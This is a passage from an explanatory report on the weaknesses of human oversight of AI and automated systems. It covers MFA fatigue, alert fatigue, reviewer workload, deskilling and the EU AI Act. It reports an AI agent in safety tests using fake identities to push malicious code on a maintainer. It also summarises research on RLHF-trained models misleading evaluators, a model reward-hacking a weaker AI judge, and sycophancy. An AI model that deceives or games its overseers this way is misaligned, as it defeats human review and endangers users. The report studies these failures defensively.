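The intruder then got into several other employees' accounts and downloaded internal messages and invoice information. When Uber published these details, it was still investigating but had seen no sign that the intruder had reached customer data or the systems that run its apps.

Fatigue may not be the whole explanation. InfoQ (2022) reports that the attacker also posed as Uber's IT staff, so the contractor may have given in to annoyance, trusted an impostor, or both.

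Repeated requests are dangerous even to someone who almost always answers correctly. Suppose a worker has a 1% chance of wrongly approving any one request, and each decision is independent. The chance of at least one wrong approval in n requests is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, or about 10% for ten requests and 63% for 100. A limit of three requests would keep it at about 3%. Fatigue would increase the risk further in a long series.

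The clearest warning sign is a request that arrives when the worker isn't logging in. The phone shows a request only after someone enters the right password, so even one unexpected request suggests that somebody else has the password. The US cybersecurity agency CISA therefore advises workers to report such requests and security staff to investigate every refusal.

### Why number matching works

With *number matching*, the login screen shows a number that the user must type into the phone app. CISA's *Implementing Number Matching in MFA Applications* (2022) gives two reasons this helps. Workers who aren't logging in can't see the number, so they can't approve a request by accident or to stop the interruptions. Each attempt also has a new number, so an attacker gains little by sending more requests.

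A reminder to be careful helps only if a tired person acts on it. Number matching works even if the person is careless, because they don't have the number they would need to approve the login request.

A similar design, which shows a code on both devices and asks the user to compare them before pressing "approve", lacks this advantage because a careless user can skip the comparison. The US standards agency NIST no longer accepts this method, according to the *Change Log* for its login guidelines. In a public comment on the 2024 draft, Chris Carpenter of the security company Wiz quoted the agency's reason, which was that users became more likely to approve without comparing the codes. He asked NIST to keep allowing the method where the system also authenticates the device.

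CISA calls number matching an interim measure and prefers login methods that also resist phishing, in which an attacker tricks someone into giving away access. According to SecurityWeek's summary of the agency's position, number matching resists floods of requests but remains vulnerable to phishing. It might therefore not have stopped the Uber intruder if he succeeded mainly through impersonation. CISA gives no figure for how much number matching reduces intrusions, so the case for it rests on how it works. A company could measure the effect by counting how often workers approve test logins they didn't start, before and after it introduces number matching.

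An organization would have to adapt number matching for AI agents. The person who started the agent can see any number on its screen, so typing that number would show only that she was present. She would have to enter something she can find only by checking. For a payment, the software could hide the account number the agent submitted and ask her to enter the one from the supplier's file. If the two differ, the payment stops, even if she suspected nothing. This would take too long for routine actions, and it would fail if the agent could edit the supplier's file. It is also an untested extension of the login method, so the organization should try it with seeded errors first.

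### True warnings that nobody acted on

In 2013, thieves stole about 40 million card numbers from Target, a US retail chain, and personal information about up to 70 million customers. *A "Kill Chain" Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014), a Senate Commerce Committee staff report based on press accounts and expert analyses, reconstructs the breach. Target's security software raised urgent alerts on November 30, when the intruders installed programs for moving data out of the network, and again on December 2 and 3, when they updated those programs. Antivirus software had flagged the same server around November 28.

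Attackers began transferring the stolen data out on December 2, so Target had about two days after the first urgent alerts to prevent the loss. Its security team didn't act on the alerts. Company officials testified that they learned of the breach on December 12, when the Justice Department contacted them.

The evidence that Target was a case of alert fatigue is weak, although people often cite it as one. The committee's staff wrote only that the security team could have taken the alert for a false positive if the system raised alarms frequently. They didn't establish how many alerts the team received or how many were true. The alert also had a generic name, "malware.binary", which gave a busy analyst little reason to treat it as special. A warning that named the server and the data at risk might have worked better.

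The intruder at Uber stayed locked out until someone approved a request, but the malicious programs at Target kept running until someone intervened. The security software could have deleted them automatically, but Target's team had not allowed this. That may have been reasonable, since automatic deletion can destroy legitimate files after a false alarm. A milder default would be to isolate a suspicious file or cut a server's outgoing connections until someone decides, since staff can reverse either step.

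Attacks that flood users with login requests are well documented. CISA wrote its guidance to counter them, and Uber attributed its intrusion to Lapsus$, a hacking group that it said typically used similar techniques. There is much less evidence of attackers deliberately flooding organizations with security warnings, and nothing in the committee's account suggests that Target's intruders did so.

Flooding reviewers with false warnings is still a plausible risk, because their time is limited. In the earlier example, they had time to check 200 warnings, and the strict setting produced only 81. If someone triggered 1,000 more false warnings, reviewers could check fewer than one in five of the total. Checking in random order, they would find only about eight of the 41 true warnings, even if their attention never slipped.

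Software can limit the damage from a flood of warnings by grouping those that share a source and a cause into one entry. It should keep the originals, because discarding warnings above a daily cap could remove true ones. The main sign of a flood is a sudden rise in one type of warning. When that happens, someone should keep checking the other types, since the flood may be meant to distract from them.

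### Requests that look trustworthy

Attackers can also exploit over-trust. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing the hacking ability of AI agents that had internet access and some safety filters turned off. During the tests, an agent built on Anthropic's Mythos 5 used fake identities to press the maintainer of a public software project to accept malicious code. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm. AISI can't yet say how far the agent treated the exercise as fictional, but it warns that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, and that this depended on human vigilance rather than a technical barrier.

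One party can use fake identities to make its opinion look like several people's, but ten accounts it controls provide no more evidence for a change than one. A reviewer should be suspicious if the supporters have little history, press for a quick decision, or vouch for the author without discussing the change itself. She can test the code on an isolated machine instead of relying on their support. If the author's identity matters, she can confirm it through contact details that the project already had.

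SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent*, citing Reuters, reports that the maintainer also had help from a student at the University of Texas at Dallas, who warned that the change contained malware. The agent then tried to discredit him using another fake account. The student had no formal role in approving the change, so the project was lucky that he looked at it.

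An organization can instead require a second reviewer. Suppose two people each perform like Reviewer B in the earlier example, stopping 60% of wrong outputs and rejecting 10% of right ones. If they judge independently and either can reject an output, together they stop 84% of wrong outputs but also reject 19% of right ones. With the AI error rate and the harm per mistake from that example, total harm falls from 890 units to 491, not counting the second reviewer's time.

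Most of the gain from adding a second reviewer disappears if both reviewers believe the same false evidence, or if the second trusts the first's approval. The second reviewer should start from the work itself and decide before seeing the first reviewer's verdict.

### How training can reward convincing answers

An AI model can also become better at getting wrong answers past reviewers without anyone intending it. Developers often train models with *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). People rate or compare a model's answers, and developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those judgments. They then adjust the first model so that its answers score higher. If the raters can't tell whether an answer is right, its score can't fully reflect its correctness.

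Suppose a share s of the answers are right, and raters approve a share a of the right answers and a share w of the wrong ones. The overall approval rate is:

approval = s × a + (1 − s) × w

If half of a model's answers are right, and raters approve 80% of the right answers and 40% of the wrong ones, the overall approval rate is 60%. The model could raise that to 70% by getting three quarters of its answers right. It could also reach 70% without getting more answers right, if its wrong answers became convincing enough for raters to approve 60% of them. Training on approval rewards both changes equally, and the second may be easier when right answers are hard to find.

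*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) tested whether this happens. The researchers trained small language models to answer questions about long stories and to write programs. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to judge each program. The researchers measured how often people accepted wrong outputs, counting only problems the model got wrong both before and after training.

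| Task and source of the reward | Change in overall approval | Wrong outputs accepted before training | Wrong outputs accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Story questions, ratings of similar answers | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Story questions, general chatbot preferences | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Evaluators approved more of the outputs, but the share of correct outputs barely rose. They spent at least as long on the trained models' outputs, so they weren't trying less hard. On the story questions, the trained models gave more consistent arguments for wrong answers and backed them with more convincing invented evidence. Their faulty programs were harder to read but often passed the few tests the evaluators wrote.

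The size of these effects is now in serious doubt. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and published their findings in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* In the story task, the reward model never saw the story. The model in training saw only the beginning, which in about 86% to 88% of cases lacked the information needed to answer the question. It could therefore hardly learn to answer correctly, and could mainly learn to be persuasive. In the programming task, the software also cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions.

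Chandna and colleagues repeated one of the two story experiments with a newer model, the full stories and some smaller corrections. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas the original experiment had found no improvement. When they kept the newer model but cut the stories again, accuracy stayed near chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. They did not repeat the human evaluations or retrain the programming model. They report that the original researchers defended the reward model's limited information as part of a realistic design.

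Wen and colleagues' percentages are therefore a poor estimate of what ordinary training does. Their experiment is better evidence about an extreme case, in which neither the model nor the reward can draw on the facts. Chandna and colleagues don't dispute that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and they say this has happened in commercial systems trained on feedback from users.

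### What later work found

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model because it was too flattering, as *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) recounts. Flattery is a related problem, since people may approve an answer because it agrees with them. But training on approval doesn't always increase flattery. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey, cites work by Shapira and Benade in which whether flattery rose or fell depended on the bias in people's comparisons. If raters reward polite corrections, training could reduce flattery. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) cautions that most earlier evidence is observational and doesn't cleanly separate the possible causes.

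Experiments that control the reward provide more direct evidence. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026), researchers rewarded models of three sizes only for successful persuasion. The models made more use of tactics that the researchers classed as misaligned, and in at least one model the change carried over to other tasks, such as giving nutrition advice. Penalizing those tactics and starting from a better-prepared model gave a better balance between persuasiveness and alignment. Rewarding persuasion itself is more extreme than rewarding ordinary approval.

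In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) studied the same problem with an AI judge instead of human raters. They trained a Gemini model on mathematics problems and rewarded it when the judge, a weaker model, accepted its answer. The reward kept rising while accuracy began to fall, because the model learned to produce wrong answers that the judge accepted.

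The researchers then added a critic, which argued against each answer before the judge decided. The judge stayed about as good at telling right answers from wrong ones, and accuracy no longer declined after its peak. The peak rose only from 72.6% to 74.7%, compared with 77.3% for a model rewarded directly for correct answers. In early trials, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, because the judge favored length. A limit of up to 150 words prevented this but left less room for a careful explanation. The judge was a fixed model, so a human reviewer might respond differently.

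Poor review could also affect future models. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes a possible feedback loop in which training reinforces the effects of degraded oversight. If a tired user approves a harmful action and the developer treats her approval as a sign of quality, the next model may be more likely to propose that action. This is an argument in a position paper, and the size of the effect is unknown. A developer can reduce the risk by leaving quick, routine approvals out of the training data.

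An organization that buys an AI system can't see most of the system's training, but after each update it can compare how often reviewers approve outputs with how often the outputs are correct, as judged by experts with enough time or by an objective test. If approval rises and correctness doesn't, the outputs may have become more convincing without becoming better.

Some of the errors in this test should come from the new model itself. Wen and colleagues found that their trained models made fewer of the obvious mistakes that evaluators usually look for first, so reviewers might catch most of the errors that testers insert by hand but miss the model's own. Software that detects deliberate deception may not help either. One method almost perfectly identified flawed programs from a model built to sabotage code, but it did little better than chance on Wen and colleagues' trained model.

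### Weaknesses, warning signs and fixes

Every fix below slows down legitimate work or takes up staff time, so the strongest ones belong where a mistake would be serious and hard to undo. Some fixes also create a new weakness. For example, if an account locks after three refused requests, an attacker can lock a worker out on purpose, so the company needs a safe way to restore access.

| Weakness | Warning sign | Fix | Cost |
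|---|---|---|---|
| An attacker can keep asking until someone approves | Several requests in a short time, or one that the person didn't start | Rate limit: pause after a few refusals and alert security staff | Locks out some legitimate users |
| A person can approve without checking | Very fast approvals, or approval of seeded errors | Second channel for confirmation: require a detail that isn't in the request | Adds time to every approval and may not stop phishing |
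| The requester supplies all the evidence | Sources and supporters that all trace back to the requester | Independent evidence: check the original record, or test the work in isolation | Takes time and access, and some claims have no independent source |
| One person's judgment decides | Pressure on a single reviewer to decide quickly | Second reviewer, who decides before seeing the first verdict | Up to twice the labor, and more good outputs rejected |
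| Harm continues when nobody answers | Serious warnings that remain open | Safe default: block or isolate until someone decides | Delays legitimate work, and in medicine the delay itself can do harm |
| False warnings can crowd out true ones | A sudden rise in one type of warning | Rate limit on interruptions: group repeated warnings and keep the originals | A grouping mistake can hide a separate problem |
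| Training rewards approval more than correctness | Approval rises after an update but accuracy doesn't | Independent evidence: compare a sample of outputs with verified answers | Expert time after every update |

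## What training, staffing and legal duties add

An organization often can't change the AI system it has bought, but it can change its reviewers' training, workload and authority. European Union law will soon require some of this.

### Telling people about failures or showing them

Trainers can tell reviewers that a system makes mistakes and that people tend to trust it too much, or they can let reviewers work with the system while it fails. Telling reviewers has not worked well on its own. The students in Skitka's study knew that their aid could err and still followed most of its wrong directives. Wrong advice also worsened the physicians' performance in Qazi and colleagues' trial, despite their 20-hour course.

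Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) compared the two approaches in *Misuse of Automated Decision Aids*. Their 24 participants supervised a simulated process-control system with help from an aid that diagnosed faults and recommended repairs. One group only heard that the aid could be wrong, while the other also saw it give wrong diagnoses during training. The researchers recorded how much of the relevant information participants opened before acting on a diagnosis.

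Participants who had experienced failures checked more of the information, though still not all of it. When the aid later gave a wrong diagnosis, the people who followed it tended to be those who checked least. But incomplete checking did not always lead to an error, and the experiment was small. The experiment is therefore better evidence that exposure to failures increases checking than that such exposure prevents wrong decisions.

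In a follow-up study, *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (2012), Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch found that an aid's failures changed people's behavior more than its reliable performance did. Some people who followed wrong advice had opened the information that contradicted it, but either discounted it or didn't take it in. A hospital should therefore judge its training by the errors that reviewers catch, because these people would look careful in a log of opened records.

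*Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), guidance from the European Data Protection Supervisor, the privacy regulator for EU institutions, recommends that training include examples of the system's failures and how to respond to them. It says that direct exposure to failures can reduce automation bias, citing a single study of missed alarms in process control. The advice is sensible, but someone who has seen a system miss a fault may learn to check for faults when there is no alarm without becoming more careful about the system's diagnoses. Training should therefore include both wrong recommendations and missing ones, preferably from the system's own record.

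A hospital could test whether including AI failures in training improves review by randomly assigning new reviewers to a standard course or to the same course with failures added. Some months later, it would compare how many seeded errors each group caught and how many correct outputs each rejected. To detect a rise in the catch rate from 40% to 60% with 80% power, it would need about 95 seeded errors per group. The actual number would be higher because results from the same reviewer are not independent.

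### A comparison with phishing training

Employers have long trained staff to recognize phishing emails, often by sending fake ones. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) reports an eight-month randomized trial of such training with more than 19,500 employees of UC San Diego Health, a Californian hospital system. The employees received ten simulated phishing campaigns. Those who clicked the link in a fake email saw a training page or, in the control group, an error page. The training pages gave either general advice or an explanation of the particular email, and some were interactive.

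Trained employees fell for the simulated phishing emails only 1.7 percentage points less often than untrained ones. The choice of email mattered far more, since fewer than 2% of recipients fell for the least effective one and about 31% fell for the most effective. The researchers also found no significant link between how recently employees had completed their annual security course and how likely they were to fall for an email.

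Most people spent a minute or less on the training page, and many closed it immediately. Employees who completed the interactive training were 19% less likely to fail later, but they had chosen to complete it and may already have been more careful.

Reading email differs from reviewing AI outputs, which people know they are supposed to do carefully. The trial also trained only those who clicked, so it measures the effect of a whole program rather than of a lesson that everyone completes. But many organizations might plan something similar for AI review, with an occasional seeded error and a short lesson for anyone who misses it. They should expect only a small improvement from the lesson, though the seeded errors would still be useful for measurement.

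Training that lets people experience the automation's failures has the most direct evidence for reducing over-reliance, though that evidence comes from small simulations. Repeated practice with immediate feedback may also help, and may partly explain why airport screeners' scores on fake threats rose. No comparable evidence shows that a lecture on automation bias helps people catch more errors.

### Attention, breaks and caseload

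Even a well-trained reviewer gets tired. In the 1940s, the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer move around a dial for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They missed more jumps after the first half hour. Bainbridge's half-hour limit comes from this line of research.

AI review is usually busier than watching a dial, so the limit may not apply exactly. The number of items reviewed may matter as much as the time spent, which could explain why Anthropic's testers did worse in longer sessions. An organization could start by limiting both hours and items, then adjust the limits by comparing catch rates early and late in a shift.

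Mitchell and colleagues recommend enforced breaks, rotation between tasks, and shifts that divide long or high-stakes work among several people. In *Rest Is Best* (2015), Helton and Russell found that rest restored performance on a monitoring task better than switching to another task did. Moving a tired reviewer from one queue of AI outputs to another may therefore do little for her attention, but rotating her to work without AI lets her practice the skill she needs for checking.

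The law limits caseload in some professions. US federal rules let a laboratory worker examine at most 100 cervical smear slides by eye in 24 hours, over no less than eight hours, which allows an average of 4.8 minutes per slide. A supervisor must also set a personal limit for each worker based on performance, and the laboratory must recheck at least 10% of the slides that workers judged normal. The same combination of a ceiling, a personal limit and a recheck would suit AI review well, though the number 100 has no special meaning there.

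### Working out the minutes per item

A manager can estimate the time available for each item from the length of the shift S, breaks B, other duties D and the number of items N:

minutes per item = (S − B − D) / N

Suppose a reviewer works 480 minutes, including 60 minutes of breaks and 120 minutes of meetings, calls and other duties, which leaves 300 minutes for review. If her queue contains 150 items, she has two minutes for each, but if a proper check takes five minutes, she can complete only 60.

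She could check 60 items properly or all 150 quickly. Suppose a five-minute check catches 80% of errors, and each extra minute catches the same share of the remaining errors, as in Lijo's model. The best choice then depends on how long she needs to open the record and find her place before looking for errors.

| How she uses the 300 minutes | Share of all errors caught |
|---|---|
| Checks 60 random items for 5 minutes each | 32% |
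| Checks all 150 for 2 minutes each, with no time lost to opening records | 47% |
| Checks all 150 for 2 minutes each, losing 1.5 minutes per item to opening records | 21% |
| Checks the 60 riskiest items for 5 minutes each, if they contain 70% of the errors | 56% |

Short checks can work when the evidence is already on the screen, but not when the reviewer spends most of the time searching for it. Ranking items by risk helps more, provided the ranking is good. With both methods, a large share of the errors still gets through, and a manager who records only that "a human reviewed the queue" would not know this.

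Checking all 150 items for five minutes each would take 750 minutes, which would fill the reviewing time of two and a half reviewers. If the work arrives unevenly, a manager might plan to fill only 80% of each person's reviewing time, which would require four reviewers. Without enough reviewers, the organization has to send them fewer items or openly accept more errors.

The EDPS warns that sample reviews often happen after decisions have taken effect and don't protect people whose cases aren't selected. It recommends sampling more heavily where the risk is high or the system's confidence is low, and making sure the sample represents different groups of people.

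### Authority and incentives

Time reserved for review helps only if reviewers can use it without being penalized. Under Robodebt, an Australian scheme that from 2016 to 2019 automatically identified supposed welfare overpayments, staff were formally responsible for reviewing debt notices. According to the EDPS, many processed the notices without proper review, partly because managers set volume targets. In Poland, advisers at employment offices could override an algorithm that sorted job seekers into categories, but some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides.

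The EDPS also describes experiments by Gaudeul and colleagues with 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending. Some received recommendations from an AI designed to reduce discrimination, and others from an AI that was not. The participants were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones. They tended to put their company's interests before fairness, and more time would not have changed that priority.

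Mitchell and colleagues suggest removing output targets that discourage scrutiny, keeping the review separate from anyone who benefits from approval, and tracking whether review times fall while approval rates stay the same. But they warn that this tracking is a form of workplace surveillance, and that a measure can stop working once it becomes a target. If a hospital rewarded long review times, for example, staff could leave a case open while they did something else. Using the data to adjust workloads would be safer than using it to rank individual reviewers.

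### Losing skill through routine AI use

Reviewers may also lose the ability to do the work they are checking. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. AI can mark suspicious spots on the video as the doctor watches. In *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk After Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (2025), Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues studied four Polish centers that introduced such a system at the end of 2021. They compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the system was introduced with those done without AI in the three months after.

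| Examinations without AI | Number | At least one adenoma found |
|---|---|---|
| Before routine AI use | 795 | 28.4% |
| After routine AI use | 648 | 22.4% |

The detection rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The doctors were experienced, so the fall cannot be due to their never having learned to search. One possible cause is that they had come to rely on the AI's marks to direct their attention.

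The study didn't randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI over the whole period, so changes in patients, workload or other practices between the two periods could have caused the fall. After the AI arrived, the date of an examination determined whether the doctor used it, so doctors were less likely to have chosen easier patients for one method. The study also didn't test whether detection recovered after a period without AI, so it can't distinguish a lasting loss of skill from a habit that doctors could quickly reverse.

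Schlicker's physicians kept their unaided accuracy throughout a single session, but skill could still decline over months.

A hospital can protect skill by having doctors do some cases without AI, and use those cases to watch for a decline. It should track the decline by department rather than by individual doctor, because detecting a fall from 28.4% to 22.4% with 80% power would require about 820 unaided examinations in each period. Decision-first review might also help, since it requires an unaided judgment on every case, but this still needs testing.

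### Does oversight degrade the overseer?

Mitchell and colleagues extend this concern to AI agents, where they argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". In their view, people who delegate tasks to an agent get less practice at those tasks and lose track of the work. They must then approve a rapid stream of actions, which tires them and encourages shortcuts. Better agents make the problem worse, because they need help only rarely and in the hardest cases.

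Much of the evidence comes from other kinds of work. The table sorts the main items Mitchell and colleagues cite, along with Anthropic's experiment on permission requests.

| Evidence | Is it about people overseeing agents? | Does it show a decline over time? |
|---|---|---|
| Two studies of developers who use coding agents | Yes | No, it shows how they work now |
| Personal accounts of tedious AI supervision | Partly | Only as people remember it |
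| The colonoscopy study | No | Yes, but without random assignment |
| Brain recordings of people writing essays with a language model | No | It concerns brain connectivity, not the ability to catch errors |
| Anthropic's experiment | Yes | Possibly, within a session |

In one of the two developer studies, which Passi co-wrote, developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do and assumed code was correct if it passed its tests. They also became distant from the code they had to review. This is direct evidence of weak oversight, but it doesn't show that these developers used to be better at it. To show that, researchers would have to test the same people before and after months of agent use, and compare them with similar people who used agents less.

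Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the person must authorize as they happen. They also argue that agents are changing too quickly for people to catch up. Both replies are plausible arguments rather than measurements. Anthropic's finding that experienced users interrupt their agents more often suggests some adaptation.

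The evidence so far suggests that people oversee agents poorly under current designs. Whether overseeing agents also causes a lasting loss of ability is still unknown. A company could test this by having randomly chosen developers do a fifth of their tasks without an agent, then checking after six months whether they find more deliberately planted faults than their colleagues. In the meantime, it could introduce breaks and some unaided practice, since both are fairly cheap and have other benefits.

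### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, divides responsibility between *providers*, who develop AI systems and put them on the market, and *deployers*, who use them in their work. Its strictest duties apply to high-risk systems. Examples on the European Commission's *AI Act* page include software that scores exams, sorts job applications or decides who can get a loan, and AI safety components in robot-assisted surgery.

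Three articles bear directly on human review:

| Article | Who must act | What they must do | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Providers and deployers of any AI system | Take measures to support their staff's AI literacy | Since February 2025, in a softer form since July 2026 |
| 14 | Providers of high-risk systems | Design systems that people can oversee effectively, and enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias | December 2027 or August 2028 |
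| 26 | Deployers of high-risk systems | Assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support | December 2027 or August 2028 |

A 2026 amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, set the later dates. According to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), the high-risk rules apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring. They apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already regulates. Lawmakers postponed the rules partly because the technical standards were late. By October 2026, standards bodies had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems, the one on quality management.

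The program that reads scans in the earlier hospital examples would probably fall under the 2028 date as part of a medical device. A coding agent that writes ordinary office software would probably not count as high-risk, so only Article 4 would apply.

The amendment also weakened Article 4, which had required organizations to *ensure* that their staff were sufficiently AI-literate. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) explains that this strict duty did not suit every organization and especially burdened smaller companies. Organizations must now take measures to support literacy, but they need not guarantee that each person reaches a certain level, according to AI Campus' *EU AI Act* (2026), an article from a German learning platform. This change may matter less for human review than it seems, because a course can teach people about AI without helping them catch more errors.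 Article 26 is more useful to a reviewer because it also covers her authority and support.

### Why awareness is a weak legal standard

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, criticize the duty to make overseers aware of automation bias. They see a considerable risk that providers will treat it as a duty to display a notice, which would probably help no more than the warning Skitka's students received. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that because Article 14 requires effective oversight, it should require measures that actually reduce over-reliance.

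The division of responsibility is also awkward. Article 14 places the duty on the provider, who controls the screen design and the instructions. But the deployer controls the workload, training and working environment, which also affect automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier therefore read Articles 14 and 26 together, so that deployers would share the duty for whatever they control. Their reading is plausible, but Article 26 doesn't mention automation bias.

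A duty of awareness is also hard to enforce. One bad decision can't show that a reviewer was biased, because she might have made the same mistake without the AI. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on experts, who could examine records such as the time spent on each decision. Seeded errors could provide better evidence. A deployer that had tested its reviewers on 100 seeded errors could show how many they caught, though not what happened in a particular case.

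People can't judge whether a reviewer over-relied on a system until they agree on whether the system was wrong, and sometimes they disagree. In an example that Laux and Ruschemeier take from Langer and colleagues, a hiring system's provider requires women's selection rate to be at least 80% of men's. The system selects three of ten women and four of ten men, a ratio of 75%. That breaks the provider's rule, but the employer may still consider the selection fair, and EU discrimination law relies more on context than on a fixed ratio.

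The Act also mentions only automation bias, although reviewers can err by rejecting good advice too. A provider might protect itself by attaching doubts to every output, which could lead reviewers to reject correct outputs more often. Those rejections would harm the deployer and the people affected by its decisions. Laux and Ruschemeier want the technical standards to refer to current research on how people work with AI, including research on other biases. They consider testing each oversight arrangement the best approach, but doubt lawmakers would require it for every high-risk system because of the cost.

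They also identify a gap in the Act. A provider can decide that a system on the high-risk list poses no significant risk, for instance because it only supports a human assessment. Article 14 then doesn't apply, although a supporting system is the kind that people can over-rely on. The 2026 amendment simplified registration for these systems, but providers must still document their reasoning, and authorities can ask to see it.

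Data protection law may cover part of this gap. It restricts decisions about people that rest solely on automated processing. In a case about the German credit-scoring company SCHUFA, the EU's highest court considered whether a lender's decision depended decisively on an automated score, even if a person formally made it. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that a decision can count as automated even when everyone has complied with Articles 14 and 26 of the EU AI Act.

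### When oversight makes a flawed system acceptable

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) examines 41 policies and argues that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight these policies require. The policies can therefore do harm, because they make faulty or controversial algorithms seem safe enough to use. They also let agencies and vendors shift responsibility to the person who was supposed to catch the error.

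Green would move the burden of proof to the agency. Before using an algorithm, it would have to show why the algorithm is appropriate and provide evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The public could then review and approve the plan. The EDPS takes a similar view, though its guidance doesn't interpret the law. It warns that relying on human operators as the final safeguard can legitimize defective systems, and it wants institutions to review systems before deployment. It also says overseers should not become scapegoats. After a missed alert, for example, investigators should ask why the operator had so many alerts.

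There is still a good case for keeping oversight duties. Green's criticism is strongest when a human reviewer is the only safeguard, but the AI Act also requires technical documentation, record-keeping and information about a system's accuracy. Removing Article 26 would not improve bad systems, and it would remove a legal reason for employers to give reviewers training and the authority to say no, which the Polish advisers often lacked in practice. Reviewers also prevent some serious harm, as the software maintainer did when he refused malicious code from the agent in AISI's tests.

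The duties become harmful when an organization justifies a system by assuming that review works. Suppose an agency makes 10,000 decisions a year with an AI that is wrong in 2% of cases. If the agency assumes that reviewers catch 95% of the 200 errors, it expects ten to get through. If reviewers catch only 30%, 140 get through. An agency that had to measure the catch rate before deployment would have to justify letting 140 errors through, improve the system or decide not to use it.
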